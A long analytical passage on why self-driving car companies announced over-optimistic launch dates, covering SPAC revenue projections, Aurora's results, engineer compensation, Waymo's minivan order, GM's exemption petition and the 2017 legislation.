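|---|---|---|
| One | 102 | 42% |
| Two | 39 | 21% |
| Three | 10 | 10% |
| Four | 1 | 0% |

The drop in accuracy from one-year to two-year forecasts is fairly well supported, but the three-year figure is based on only ten forecasts. One of them came true, so two more successes would have tripled the figure. Most of the long forecasts from the boom were not yet due when the researchers counted.

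The typical forecast was also closer to actual revenue than a success rate of 35% suggests. Half of the forecasts were at most about 4% too high. The average shortfall was 14% because 16% of the forecasts were more than twice the actual revenue. These large misses were mostly by companies that had projected very fast growth. Among the quarter of forecasts with the slowest projected growth, companies met 47% and fell short by 5% on average. In the fastest quarter, they met 18%, fell short by 34% on average, and in two cases out of five earned less than half the revenue they had projected. A self-driving company that expects to go from almost no revenue to billions belongs in the fastest group.

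Blankespoor and colleagues compared the growth that SPAC companies projected with the growth that other companies had achieved, which let them include forecasts that were not yet due. The projections averaged 116% a year. Companies that had recently gone public through an IPO had grown by 41% a year, and public companies chosen to resemble the SPAC companies had grown by 36%. At 116% a year, a company becomes about 22 times as large in four years, compared with about four times as large at 41%.

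A few extreme projections raise that average. The median SPAC projection was 48% a year, against median growth of 24% at the IPO companies, so the typical SPAC company projected about twice the growth its peers achieved, rather than three times. The gap was wider for more distant years. A company that met the average five-year projection would have been among the fastest-growing 3% of IPO companies.

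The appendix also covers companies that, like most self-driving developers, had no revenue. The median SPAC company in this group projected $931 million of revenue five years ahead. Companies that went public through an IPO before they had revenue reported a median of $1 million five years later. Many of those were probably drug developers, which can spend a decade on trials before they sell anything, so the comparison exaggerates how unrealistic the SPAC companies were. Even so, hardly any company grows from no revenue to nearly $1 billion in five years.

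Most of these companies stopped forecasting once their mergers closed. Only 38% gave investors any guidance in the following year, and it extended about seven months ahead on average. A loss of legal protection can't explain this, because the safe harbor covered them more securely as established public companies than it had during the merger. The main change was that they no longer needed shareholders to vote for a merger. The earlier projections have a partly innocent explanation, since a board that relies on projections when it approves a merger usually has to show them to shareholders. But companies put these projections in their sales presentations as well as in the legal documents.

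### Whether investors saw through them

If investors had known how much to discount these projections, a bold forecast would have helped a company little. Dambra and colleagues tested this on 373 mergers announced between 2010 and mid-2022. In the five days around the publication of the investor presentation, the SPAC's shares did better when the company projected faster growth. They estimated that projecting growth of 80% a year instead of 40% would raise the return on the shares by only one or two percentage points. The company's owners would have gained more earlier, when they negotiated the price with the sponsor.

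Small investors bought more shares in companies with higher projections, and Twitter users mentioned those companies more often. Institutional investors showed no consistent response. In the year after the merger, the companies that projected the fastest growth did worse than public companies of similar size in the same industry, and shareholders were more likely to sue them over misleading statements. An earlier version of the study, *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* by Dambra, Even-Tov and George, used 142 mergers and found that the companies with the highest projections had the worst returns after six months, a year and two years.

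These results suggest that small investors took the projections too literally. In Stein's model, where investors expect exaggeration and correct for it, bold forecasts would not lead to poor returns later. But most of the mergers happened in 2020 and 2021, shortly before interest rates rose and investors turned against companies whose profits were years away. Comparing each company with others in its industry removes only part of that effect. Dambra and colleagues also warn that they could not properly match companies with high projections to companies with low ones, because few companies projecting very fast growth had much revenue to begin with.

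### Aurora's projections and results

In July 2021 Aurora agreed to merge with Reinvent Technology Partners Y, a SPAC, in a deal that valued Aurora at $10.6 billion, excluding its cash. FreightWaves' *PACCAR, Volvo invest in self-driving tech company Aurora's $10.6B SPAC* reported that this was 5.3 times the revenue Aurora expected in 2027.

Aurora (2021) told investors it planned to start with 20 driverless trucks in late 2023, earn its first ride-hailing revenue in 2024 and break even in 2027.

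| Year | Projected driverless truck miles | Projected revenue from trucks and rides | Revenue from hauling freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 million | $2 million | None from driverless trucks |
| 2024 | 20 million | $31 million | $2.8 million, all with drivers on board |
| 2025 | 134 million | $123 million | $3 million |
| 2026 | 952 million | $622 million | $14–16 million expected |
| 2027 | 3,264 million | $2,012 million | |

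The 2024 figure, from Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q4 2024 earnings summary*, is for pilot runs before the driverless launch. *Aurora Innovation poised for sharp revenue takeoff through 2030* (Jain and Rajput, 2026) gave analysts' average revenue forecast for 2025 as $3.6 million. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported recognised revenue of $3 million, or $4 million including first-quarter pilot runs. That revenue included loads carried with a human operator on board.

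Aurora predicted its launch date far more accurately than its revenue. It began driverless deliveries about 16 months late, but its 2025 revenue was about a fortieth of what it had projected. The delay explains only part of that gap. If Aurora had grown as planned after its late launch, its 2026 revenue would fall between its original projections for 2024 and 2025, which were $31 million and $123 million, but it expects about $15 million.

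The rest of the gap comes from how slowly Aurora added trucks and miles. By January 2026 its trucks had driven a little over 250,000 driverless miles in total, most of them with an observer in the cab at a partner's request. Aurora had projected about 155 million by the end of 2025. In December 2025 it was running only ten driverless trucks, and bad weather had restricted its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time that year. Aurora's *Investor Presentation* (2026) describes a truck making eight 1,000-mile trips a week between Fort Worth and Phoenix. Even at that pace, Aurora would have needed nearly 2,300 trucks to drive the 952 million miles it projected for 2026.

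Aurora hopes to have just over 200 trucks by the end of 2026, enough to bring in about $80 million a year. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* reported revenue of $2 million and a loss of $270 million for the second quarter of 2026. Aurora kept its revenue target of $14–16 million for the year but expected to earn more than half of it in the last three months, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. In October, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Aurora expected revenue in 2027 to be 150% above its late-2026 level. If that means 150% above the $80 million rate, Aurora now expects about $200 million in 2027, a tenth of the revenue projection behind its $10.6 billion valuation.

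Analysts have since moved their forecasts of rapid growth to later years. According to Jain and Rajput, analysts in February 2026 expected ride-hailing to start late that year and trucking to bring in $2.4 billion in 2030. In 2021, the lowest of Aurora's illustrative scenarios put trucking revenue in 2030 at $6.9 billion.

Aurora's 2021 plan also fits the earlier argument about runway. Aurora expected to have about $2.5 billion in cash after the merger and to use $2.3 billion of it from 2022 to 2024, so the money would have run out early in 2025. It promised driverless trucks about a year before that point and its first ride-hailing revenue shortly before it. By its own projections, it would then have needed another $1.2 billion or so to reach 2027. Investors could have worked out from the yearly figures that Aurora would ask them for more money soon after the promised launches.

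Reinvent's people had less to gain from a quick sale than most sponsors. Three-quarters of the sponsor's shares would become theirs only if the share price reached $15, $17.50 and $20, and they and Aurora's founders agreed not to sell for up to four years. A four-year wait would have ended well after the promised launch, so it is less likely that they knowingly used a false date to sell at a high price. But Aurora still needed cash, and it disclosed conflicts of interest. Hoffman, who helped found the SPAC, also sat on Aurora's board, though FreightWaves reported that he stayed out of the SPAC discussions. Another Aurora director worked for an investment bank that would earn a fee if the merger closed.

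Aurora's projections came with the warnings that the safe harbor calls for. The company described the projections as illustrative and told prospective investors that the presentation was "not intended to form the basis of any investment decision". Yet it justified its valuation by comparing the price with the revenue it expected six years later.

### Weak companies, optimists and the 2024 rule

SPACs may have attracted weak companies. Dambra and colleagues cite an estimate by Gahng, Ritter and Zhang that going public through a SPAC cost the median company 15.1% of its market value, compared with 3.2% for an IPO. Some companies may have paid more for speed, since a SPAC merger took three to six months instead of a year or more. Others probably paid more because they could not have completed an IPO.

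Optimism explains the missed projections better than weakness does. Weakness would explain why these companies grew slowly, but not why they had projected such fast growth, since a weak company can still meet a realistic forecast. SPACs may have selected for optimistic managers, much as venture investors can, because managers who expect revenue to grow tenfold have the most to gain from a way of going public that lets them tell investors so.

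Blankespoor and colleagues found that forecasts missed by larger percentages when the SPAC did not have a serial sponsor. A sponsor that plans to bring more SPACs to the same investors has a reputation to protect, which may make it stricter about forecasts. Experienced sponsors may also be better at picking companies.

Companies were making optimistic forecasts for share sales long before the SPAC boom. In some countries, companies commonly publish a forecast with an IPO. Blankespoor and colleagues cite a review by Gounopoulos (2011) of 22 studies from 11 countries, and most of the studies found these forecasts too optimistic. So the SPAC's odd pay structure can't be the only cause of the optimism. But the IPO companies were also selling shares, so the review can't separate the effect of wanting to sell from that of ordinary overconfidence.

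In January 2024, the SEC widened the definition of a blank check company to include SPACs, which took away the safe harbor. It also made the private company legally responsible, along with the SPAC, for the merger's registration statement. Companies must now disclose who prepared their projections, why, and the main assumptions behind them. They may still publish forecasts, but the legal risk is now much closer to that of an IPO.

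If legal protection had encouraged exaggeration, projections should have become more cautious after the rule changed in 2024. But a simple before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret. The SPAC boom had already faded by the middle of 2022, so investors were warier and there were fewer deals to compare. The rule also affects which companies choose a SPAC, so more cautious projections could mean that managers had toned down their forecasts, or only that the boldest companies had stayed private.

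## Hiring and keeping engineers

Engineers, like investors, often take shares in a self-driving company years before it has anything to sell. If engineers believe the launch is near, the company can hire them with fewer shares and less cash.

### One share grant, two launch dates

Around 2016, few engineers had worked on a self-driving car, and there was no standard degree in the subject. Business Insider's *The 'father of the self-driving car' wants to solve the talent drought* reports that Sebastian Thrun, who started Google's car project, said even Google had to poach people from its other departments and teach them on the job. Top self-driving engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area earned an average of $295,000 a year, including bonuses and shares, according to pay data quoted by TechYes. A start-up with no revenue can't match that in cash for long, so it pays partly in shares, which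 may be worth little if the product never launches.

Suppose a start-up will be worth $10 billion at launch and sells a fifth of itself in each funding round, as in the earlier examples. It offers an engineer 0.01% of its shares, which she earns over four years. It needs one more round if it launches in two years and three more if it launches in six.

| | Launch in two years | Launch in six years |
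|---|---|---|
| Her stake at launch | 0.0080% | 0.0051% |
| Value at launch | $800,000 | $512,000 |
| Value today, discounted at 30% a year | $473,000 | $106,000 |
| Value today per year of work | $118,000 | $27,000 |

Waiting until the later date takes more than three-quarters off the value of the grant. If a large company offers her $75,000 a year more in salary and in shares she can sell at once, she should join the start-up if she expects a launch in two years and turn it down if she expects six. To persuade her to join with a six-year wait, the start-up would have to offer nearly three times as many shares. A 30% discount rate may be too low for her, because she has only one job, while a venture investor can spread money over dozens of companies.

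A promise to launch soon should help a company recruit engineers more than it helps keep them. An applicant may know little more than the public about how well the cars drive. After a few months at the company, she has seen how often they fail and can estimate the launch date herself. If she decides the promised date is false, she may still stay for a while because she would lose the shares she hasn't yet earned by leaving.

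### Google's pay plan

Google could afford to pay its engineers in cash, but its shares rose and fell with advertising, regardless of how the car project did. So in 2010 it created a plan to tie the car team's pay to the project. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Independent, some employees received bonuses and equity in the project on top of their salaries, and Google set these awards aside in a special entity. After several years, it multiplied the awards by a number based on periodic valuations of the project and paid out some or all of the result. In late 2015 one team member had a multiplier of 16 on awards built up over four years, which would turn $400,000 in awards into $6.4 million.

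Bloomberg's sources didn't say who carried out the valuations, and Bloomberg could not establish which measures the valuers used. Thrun had helped design the plan. Some evidence comes from Waymo's lawsuit accusing Uber of using stolen trade secrets. *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic* (2017) quoted a Waymo document called "Chauffeur Valuation Risk Factors", after the project's internal name. The document listed the ways the business could fail: the technology might not work or might cost too much, customers or regulators might reject it, or the parent company might stop paying. It refers to the project as "we", so the team probably helped value its own project.

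An Uber slide from around January 2016 put the project's value at $2.1 billion, which Bratic treated as Google's own figure from late 2015. Business Insider has reported $4.5 billion. Both figures are far below Morgan Stanley's 2018 estimate of $175 billion.

The plan paid staff more as the project's valuation rose, and payouts grew rapidly once the project passed certain milestones, although a public driverless service was still years away. Since an earlier launch makes a project more valuable, the staff had a reason to persuade whoever valued it that the launch was close. But Google was much harder to mislead than an outside investor because it could inspect the work at any time, and Bloomberg's sources did not accuse anyone of skewing a forecast.

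The payments were large even for Google. Alphabet's operating expenses rose 14% to $6.6 billion in the last quarter of 2015, and its chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, partly blamed project milestones in its newer businesses. One of Bloomberg's sources said she meant the car team's pay. Anthony Levandowski, one of the car project's leading engineers, received more than $120 million in incentive pay, according to a legal filing reported by IoT World Today (2017).

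More people left in 2016. Some veterans were now rich enough not to need a secure job, while others were frustrated with the pace of progress, doubted the new chief, John Krafcik, or wanted to start companies. Google had paid out before the launch, which removed one of their main reasons to wait for it. A more uniform pay system replaced the plan when the project became Waymo in December 2016.

### What talent cost in 2016

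In 2016, Thrun said the going rate for self-driving engineers was $10 million a person, and The Hustle repeated the figure as a minimum. That was roughly what buyers were paying for whole companies, divided by the number of engineers in them. Nobody was offering it as a salary, which would have equaled about 34 years of average Bay Area pay. Thrun had something to gain from talk of a shortage, because his online school, Udacity, had started a nine-month course for self-driving engineers.

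General Motors agreed to buy Cruise in March 2016 for a reported $1 billion, or $25 million for each of its 40 self-driving specialists. Fortune's *Uber's $680 Million Gut-Punch to Google* (2016) noted that the price included earn-outs, which a buyer pays only if the business later meets agreed conditions. GM also got two years of work on software and vehicles, so $25 million overstates what it paid for each specialist. Still, the headline price was nearly as much as the $1.1 billion Google spent on its entire car project between 2009 and 2015, a figure that IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech* found in a court document.

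In 2015 Uber hired away an entire research team from Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh and built its self-driving programme around them, Fortune reported. The programme was soon behind schedule. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, had ordered that 100,000 driverless cars be on the road by 2020. John Bares, who ran the Pittsburgh team, testified that Google was logging 15,000 miles a week on real roads while Uber was logging none, according to Courthouse News. Bares turned to Levandowski for help.

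Kalanick wanted to hire Levandowski, who wanted to start a company. Kalanick told the court he had looked for an arrangement that would let both men feel they had got their way, BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported. Levandowski left Google in January 2016 and co-founded Otto, which worked on self-driving trucks. Uber agreed to buy it that August for a reported $680 million. Otto had about 90 engineers, so the price was nominally about $7.6 million per engineer.

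Hardly any of the $680 million price for Otto was cash. Kokalitcheva (2016) reported on the day of the announcement that the sum depended on conditions. Cameron Poetzscher, Uber's head of corporate development, later gave the terms in testimony quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap*. Uber had paid $100,000 in cash and promised about 12 million of its own shares if Otto's team met certain milestones. One of these was a sensor that could detect a pedestrian in a black jacket and jeans.

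The shares would have been worth about $566 million at Uber's 2016 valuation. But Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017, before he had earned any of his 5.31 million shares, and a proposed investment by SoftBank valued Uber's shares at about a third less than before. IEEE Spectrum calculated that the rest of Otto's shares might be worth $221 million, and probably less because other engineers had left too. Even that estimate was high, because the team had met none of its milestones by September 2017, according to Bratic. Lior Ron, another Otto founder, testified that he had made $20,000 from the sale, Jeong reported in *Uber is just too underhanded to play the underdog against Waymo*. By 2018 all the co-founders had left, and Uber still hadn't paid much of the price because the team had missed its goals, Gardner Business Media reported.

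The $680 million could still influence other engineers, because most of them could not have known that Uber would never pay it. Templeton (2016), a commentator with friends among Otto's founders, called the rumoured terms "astronomical" and thought they exceeded even Cruise's. For at least a year, anyone thinking of leaving Google could compare their own prospects with that figure.

By tying the shares to results, Uber kept most of its money when the results didn't come. It still invests in self-driving companies this way. Quartz (2026) reported that Uber had committed nearly $500 million to Nuro and tied the remaining funds to milestones for driverless testing and passengers.

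### New companies and impatient engineers

An engineer who left Google to found a company had to find investors and staff, and both would ask when the product would launch. Days after Uber bought Otto, which was then eight months old, The Forward's *Meet Lior Ron, the Israeli Tech Guru* reported that Ron expected Otto's self-driving fleets to begin deploying by early 2017. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, left in August 2016 and co-founded Aurora with Sterling Anderson, the former head of Tesla's Autopilot programme. In a 2018 presentation, Aurora said it had 150 employees and was growing by about 3% a week, a pace that would more than quadruple its staff in a year.

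Google also fought one of these departures in court. An arbitration panel found that Levandowski and Ron had used Google's technology and employees to start their rival company. Levandowski was ordered to pay $179 million, Dave reported for Reuters. That was far more than Uber ever gave him for Otto.

Some new companies picked their own dates, but Argo AI inherited its deadline from Ford. Argo, led by the former Google executive Bryan Salesky, was two months old when Ford announced a $1 billion investment in it in February 2017. Six months earlier, Ford had promised a robotaxi in 2021.

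When several companies recruit from the same small group of engineers, one company's early date makes it harder for the others to be cautious. In the earlier example, an engineer who believes both companies' dates would value the same grant at $118,000 a year from the company promising two years and $27,000 a year from the one admitting to six. To compete, the cautious company can offer more shares, pay more cash or name an earlier date, which costs it nothing until that date arrives.

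The same grant also appeals more to applicants who already expect an early launch. Someone who expects a launch in two years values it at $473,000, while someone who expects it to take six years values it at $106,000 and is more likely to work elsewhere. A company can therefore end up with an optimistic staff without asking applicants about its launch date, and then has fewer employees who would object to the next date it sets.

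Levandowski's move from Google to Uber is some evidence of this sorting. In January 2016 he went over Krafcik's head and emailed Larry Page, Google's co-founder, that the car project was "broken". He argued that the cars didn't need redundant brakes and steering, and that Google should deploy the first 1,000 as soon as possible. He quit shortly afterwards, and within months he was in charge of self-driving at Uber, whose chief executive wanted 100,000 cars by 2020.

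But Levandowski's move shows an impatient engineer leaving a cautious project, which is weaker evidence that doubters avoided bold ones. People who left Google out of frustration with its progress are hard to classify, because some may have thought the cars were ready and the managers too timid, while others may have stopped believing the cars would be ready soon. Doubters who never applied to a start-up are even harder to count, because there was no resignation to report.

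### Did hiring shape the dates?

The pay and the rivalry are well documented, but they don't show that any company chose a particular date to attract engineers. At Uber, the clearest link is that the target led to the hiring. Kalanick set the 2020 target first, and Uber went looking for Levandowski's team when it fell behind.

Bares's notes from January 2016 show how Uber's 2020 target affected the value it put on an engineer. He wrote that a day with Levandowski could save the team "months towards 2020" and valued each month at $20 million. He later explained that Uber was spending that much a month and aimed to run cars without a safety driver in 2020, so reaching the goal a month sooner would save a month's costs.

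The money saved by faster development looks more valuable when the launch looks nearer. An Uber analyst estimating this value used a discount rate of 15%. At that rate, $20 million saved in 2020 was worth about $11 million in January 2016, but the same saving in 2026 would have been worth only $5 million. An over-optimistic date can therefore help a company recruit engineers but also lead it to overpay them.

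In 2017 Bares said he had believed for only three or four weeks, in early 2016, that Otto would speed Uber up, and that by August he saw the purchase as a setback. Uber was then trying to show that it had gained little from Otto, and was paying Bratic's firm $625 an hour for his work on the case. The notes were written before the lawsuit, so they are better evidence of what Bares believed when Uber was pursuing the deal.

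Private messages shown at the trial reveal plenty of rivalry. Levandowski texted Kalanick, "I just see this as a race and we need to win", and Kalanick agreed within seconds. But none of the witnesses quoted by Courthouse News, Jeong or IEEE Spectrum said that a company had announced a launch date in order to recruit or keep engineers. This counts only slightly against the idea, because the case was about trade secrets and the lawyers had little reason to ask. Offer letters or recruiting slides that used a launch date to value shares would be much stronger evidence.

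Hiring is also hard to separate from fundraising, because investors and engineers hear the same announcements. The two are easiest to separate at Waymo. When it promised a commercial driverless service by the end of 2018, it had not yet sold shares to outsiders and had no funding round to prepare for, but it was competing for engineers with companies that its own former staff had founded. Hiring therefore explains the promise better than a shortage of cash does. But Waymo's managers also had a budget to defend inside Alphabet, and they may simply have thought the cars were nearly ready.

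## Announcements aimed at partners, rivals and lawmakers

Most self-driving companies don't build cars, so they need a carmaker to supply them. Some also need governments to change rules written for human drivers. Announcing a near launch date can help with both, and it can make a competitor with a later date look slow.

### An order for up to 62,000 minivans

Waymo fits its sensors and computers to other companies' vehicles. A carmaker will set aside engineers and factory time for this only if it expects large orders. Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, became Waymo's first such partner in 2016 and adapted its Pacifica Hybrid minivan. Fiat Chrysler's *FCA US LLC Expands Partnership With Waymo* (2018), published on 31 May, announced an agreement to add up to 62,000 more minivans to Waymo's fleet. Fiat Chrysler had already delivered 600 and expected to start delivering the new ones late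 that year.

The figure of "up to" 62,000 vans was a maximum. The companies announced no minimum, price or completion date, and Waymo gave no further terms, according to *Waymo Has Ordered Way Mo' Self-Driving Chrysler Minivans* (Korosec, 2018). The companies published nothing that committed Waymo to a particular number of vans or showed what either side would owe if the number stayed small. The Finnish outlet MTV Uutiset reported that both were free to work with other partners, and that the 62,000 included "thousands" of vans already announced in January. At a list price of about $40,000 each, the full order would have cost about $2.5 billion.

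The qualification soon disappeared from some of the coverage. Sarnia News Today (2018) reported that Fiat Chrysler was selling Waymo 62,000 minivans and called it good news for the factory in Windsor, Ontario, that built them. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) recalled being excited by the announcement. He had started covering self-driving cars more closely a year earlier because he thought large-scale commercial use was near.

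Fiat Chrysler (2018) supplied the missing date the day after the announcement, when it presented its business plan for 2018 to 2022 to investors. In *A Technology Update on Autonomous Driving and Connectivity*, chief technical officer Harald Wester showed the number of Waymo's Pacifica minivans rising from 600 in 2018 to 62,600 in 2021. On another slide, he expected "true autonomy" from 2023. He didn't make clear whether that included taxis, but if it did, Waymo would have received the minivans before they could drive themselves.

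Fiat Chrysler therefore used the order to persuade its own investors. Before the presentation, people had speculated that its chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, would drop the Chrysler brand. Autocar's *Chrysler realigned as MPV-focused, shared mobility brand* reported that the brand would continue because of the Waymo partnership.

Fiat Chrysler risked little by promoting the order. Wester had advised in his slides against spending heavily on experiments or depending on a single plan, and the company was also working with BMW and the parts supplier Aptiv. It already built the Pacifica for families and had sold more than 42,000 in the first four months of 2018, according to Sarnia News Today. At that pace, the order for 62,000 equaled about six months of sales.

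In March 2019 Fiat Chrysler said it would end the third shift at its Windsor plant that autumn, cutting 1,500 jobs. The Truth About Cars (2019) reported that union officials suspected weak Pacifica sales were the cause. Fiat Chrysler would have had more reason to keep the shift if it had been preparing to build tens of thousands of extra Pacificas by 2021, although Windsor also made another minivan.

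Waymo took fewer than 1,000 Pacificas in all, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Pacifica Hybrids Are Going Away In Favor Of An All-EV Fleet*, which covered their retirement in 2023. It already had 600 before the announcement, so it received fewer than 400 of the 62,000 additional minivans, or less than 1%. Waymo's switch to electric Jaguars explains some of the shortfall. But its whole fleet, including the Jaguars, was only about 700 vehicles in early 2022, so it had no use for tens of thousands of minivans.

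Waymo and Fiat Chrysler stayed on good terms, and in July 2020 Waymo announced that it had become Fiat Chrysler's exclusive supplier of Level 4 technology (Waymo, 2020). But to outsiders, Waymo's vehicle order was poor evidence that a launch was near. A large order is a costly signal, one that is expensive to send if the claim is false, only when the buyer must pay for vehicles it turns out not to need.

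### Matching a rival's year

Companies in other industries have long announced products before they exist. Announced software that arrives very late or never is called vaporware. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that an early announcement can lead customers to wait for the new product instead of buying one already on sale. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao argued in *Truth or Consequences* (2001), a study of the software industry, that some companies knowingly announce unrealistic dates to discourage competitors from entering a market.

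Suppose a ride-hailing company wants to choose one self-driving supplier for the next ten years. Developer A's cars will be ready in three years and earn the company $10 million a year, or $70 million by the end of the contract. Developer B's cars would earn $12 million a year but need six years, for a total of $48 million. If B promises them in four years, its total appears to be $72 million, so it wins the contract, and the company learns of the delay only after it has turned A away.

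Carmakers' dates in 2016 and 2017 fit this kind of competition. In July 2016, BMW, working with the chipmaker Intel and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gave 2021 as its date for self-driving cars. Ford gave the same year six weeks later, and in November 2017 GM gave investors a date of 2019. But similar dates don't prove that the companies copied each other. Carmakers talked to the same suppliers and watched the same demonstrations, so they could have made the same mistake independently.

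The fear of being left behind is easier to document. Oliver Mitchell, a venture investor, told The Robot Report that Detroit feared "Google was going to eat GM's lunch". He said Ford and other carmakers made acquisitions because GM had bought Cruise, and parts suppliers then bought developers because their competitors were doing so. Chang-Zunino (2025), in *Navigating the vision-reality gap in technological transitions*, drew on more than 1,000 news articles and also concluded that carmakers saw the technology companies as a threat to their existence. This fear explains why carmakers spent so much so quickly, but it is weaker evidence about how they chose their dates, because a frightened company could also have invested heavily without naming a year.

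Rivals sometimes made announcements on the same day too. Business Insider's *Waymo and Fiat-Chrysler are bulking up their self-driving partnership* (2018) noted that Waymo's order for Fiat Chrysler minivans was announced alongside news that GM and SoftBank were putting $3.35 billion into Cruise. Waymo may have been trying to take some of GM's publicity, but the order may just as well have been timed for Fiat Chrysler's investor presentation the next day.

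Volkswagen declined to match its rivals' dates. According to a November 2019 column in Claims Journal, Alexander Hitzinger, who ran its self-driving subsidiary, said that even Waymo was "a long way away from commercializing the technology". He expected Volkswagen's own vehicles by the mid-2020s, while Ford was still aiming for 2021. Both carmakers had chosen the same developer, Argo AI, so different technology can't easily explain the gap of several years. Ford had announced its date three years earlier and would have had to retract it in public, whereas Volkswagen had started late and had less to retract.

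Hitzinger also spoke when a cautious date had become less embarrassing. Cruise had dropped its 2019 launch that July. In the same week as the column, Daimler's chairman, Ola Källenius, announced a "reality check" on the promise the company had made that March of 10,000 robotaxis by 2021. Hitzinger's date is therefore weaker evidence that companies were free to ignore their rivals' dates than a mid-2020s date named in 2017 would be. Even his date was too early if he meant a driverless service, since Volkswagen was still testing its vans in Hamburg with safety monitors in mid-2025.

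The Claims Journal columnist argued that nobody had forced established carmakers to promise self-driving cars, since many governments were pushing them towards electric cars but none required them to replace human drivers. That is true of governments, but carmakers may still have felt pressure from shareholders, who could see what rivals were promising.

### GM's car without a steering wheel

Many US vehicle safety standards are written for vehicles with human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces them, can exempt a limited number of vehicles. On 11 January 2018 GM asked it to exempt a version of the electric Chevrolet Bolt that had no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* lists parts of 16 standards that GM wanted to meet in other ways or not at all.

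GM gave a launch year in its public announcement but not in the introduction to its petition. In the announcement, carried by Style Magazine's *Meet the Cruise AV* (2018), GM asked for permission to deploy the car in 2019. *GM Wants to Launch a Self-Driving Car Without a Steering Wheel* (Korosec, 2018) also linked the request to a robotaxi launch by that year. In the introduction to General Motors' *Safety Petition* (2018), the company instead argued that the matter was urgent because more than 100 people died on American roads every day, and each day of delay meant more deaths that self-driving cars could prevent.

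This argument assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers. Even if they are, GM was asking to deploy only 2,500 a year. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 125 million miles. At the 2015 US death rate, human drivers would have one or two fatal accidents over that distance, so even a perfect fleet would save only one or two lives a year. Any larger benefit would have to come from what GM and regulators learned, which is a reasonable case for a trial but doesn't make a particular launch year urgent.

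NHTSA did not ask for public comments on GM's petition until March 2019. That December its acting head, James Owens, told Reuters that the agency was still reviewing the petition and suggested that it would decide in 2020, according to The Truth About Cars' *GM Still Pushing Cars Without Steering Wheels, Talking With NHTSA* (2019). In October 2020 Cruise said that GM would withdraw the petition and file a new one for a different vehicle, the Origin, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. When GM filed the new petition, it planned to start delivering the Origin in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet. GM shelved the vehicle in 2024.

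NHTSA's slow review would have stopped GM from launching this particular car in 2019, but GM could still have launched a robotaxi service with ordinary Bolts, which had steering wheels and needed no exemption. Cruise used Bolts when it began charging for driverless rides in 2022. When Cruise postponed the 2019 launch, it said it needed more testing.

### The self-driving bills of 2017

NHTSA could exempt no more than 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer, and carmakers wanted Congress to raise the limit. The industry also wanted national rules to override conflicting state laws. GM, Volvo, Toyota and Lyft sent witnesses to a House hearing in February 2017. In September the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have let each manufacturer deploy 25,000 exempt vehicles in the first year and 100,000 a year by the third. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, in October,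 but the full Senate never voted on it.

The companies' public dates made the old limit look like a serious obstacle. If GM was going to launch at scale in 2019, it might soon need far more than 2,500 cars without steering wheels. More than four years after the House vote, Waymo's entire fleet was still well below 2,500 cars. Those cars had steering wheels, so the limit didn't apply to them, and Congress could have waited without delaying Waymo's service.

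It is much less clear that companies chose early dates to influence Congress. Ford had named 2021 a year before the House vote, and GM gave investors its 2019 date two months after the vote. Lawmakers also had other reasons to support the bills, including road deaths and competition from abroad. An early date could even work against the industry, because weak safety protections matter more if the cars are about to arrive. Several Democratic senators blocked the AV START Act because they thought its protections were too weak.

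Companies can also influence lawmakers by running trials. *Promise of the obsolete* (2020) examined Norway's 2017 law on testing self-driving vehicles, using public comments on the draft law and interviews with people running the first trial under it. It concluded that companies running trials gained significant influence over how institutions understood the technology and what those institutions might later require of it.

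### Can a promise help to make itself true?

The Norwegian study belongs to the sociology of expectations, which is research on how promises about a technology affect its development. Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, described a cycle in 1993. A broad promise attracts supporters, who turn it into specific requirements, and developers then have to meet those requirements or revise the promise. For example, "Robotaxis by 2021" might lead a carmaker to ask for a sensor that costs under $1,000 by 2020, and lead a sensor company to hire people to design it.

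The best argument for early dates is that they helped companies invest at the same time. Suppose a sensor maker can build a factory for $100 million and will earn $300 million if carmakers launch robotaxis, but nothing if they don't. It should build the factory only if it thinks the chance of a launch is more than one in three. The carmakers won't commit until they expect cheap sensors. If everyone puts the chance of a launch at 20%, nobody invests and the robotaxis don't arrive. If a widely believed date raises that estimate to 50%, everyone invests, which makes a launch more likely.

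An honest date might not have had the same effect, because venture investors would have put little money into a launch expected in 2028, even if they had been sure of it. On this view, Americans would not have robotaxis in 2026 if companies had not been too optimistic in 2016. Chang-Zunino found that the early visions brought talent and capital into the industry.

But shared belief works best when the main obstacle is that companies are waiting for one another. It can help get a sensor factory built on time, but it can't do much to shorten research when nobody knows how long that will take. Waymo also fits the argument poorly, because Google started funding the project in 2009, years before the rush of launch dates, and Alphabet kept funding it when those dates passed. The boom may have given Waymo cheaper parts and more engineers to hire, but it also meant that many other companies were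 trying to hire them.

A promise can also lead people to prepare for the wrong thing, since a city that believes self-driving cars can manage on their own has no reason to plan for the help they will need. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) drew on more than 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others involved in the technology. Developers publicly described cars that could cope with the world as it was, but privately acknowledged how much the cars depended on detailed maps, support staff and other outside help. Tesla likewise gave California's regulator a more modest account of its software than it gave the public.

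Companies that had relied on the launch dates were in trouble when those dates passed. The sensor makers Ibeo and Quanergy became insolvent in late 2022, around the time Argo AI closed. They had other problems, but carmakers were also buying far fewer sensors for driverless cars than the launch dates of 2016 and 2017 had implied. Chang-Zunino describes a wider retreat after 2021, when many companies turned to simpler driver-assistance systems. Even companies that had never named an early date then had to raise money from investors who had become wary of the whole industry.

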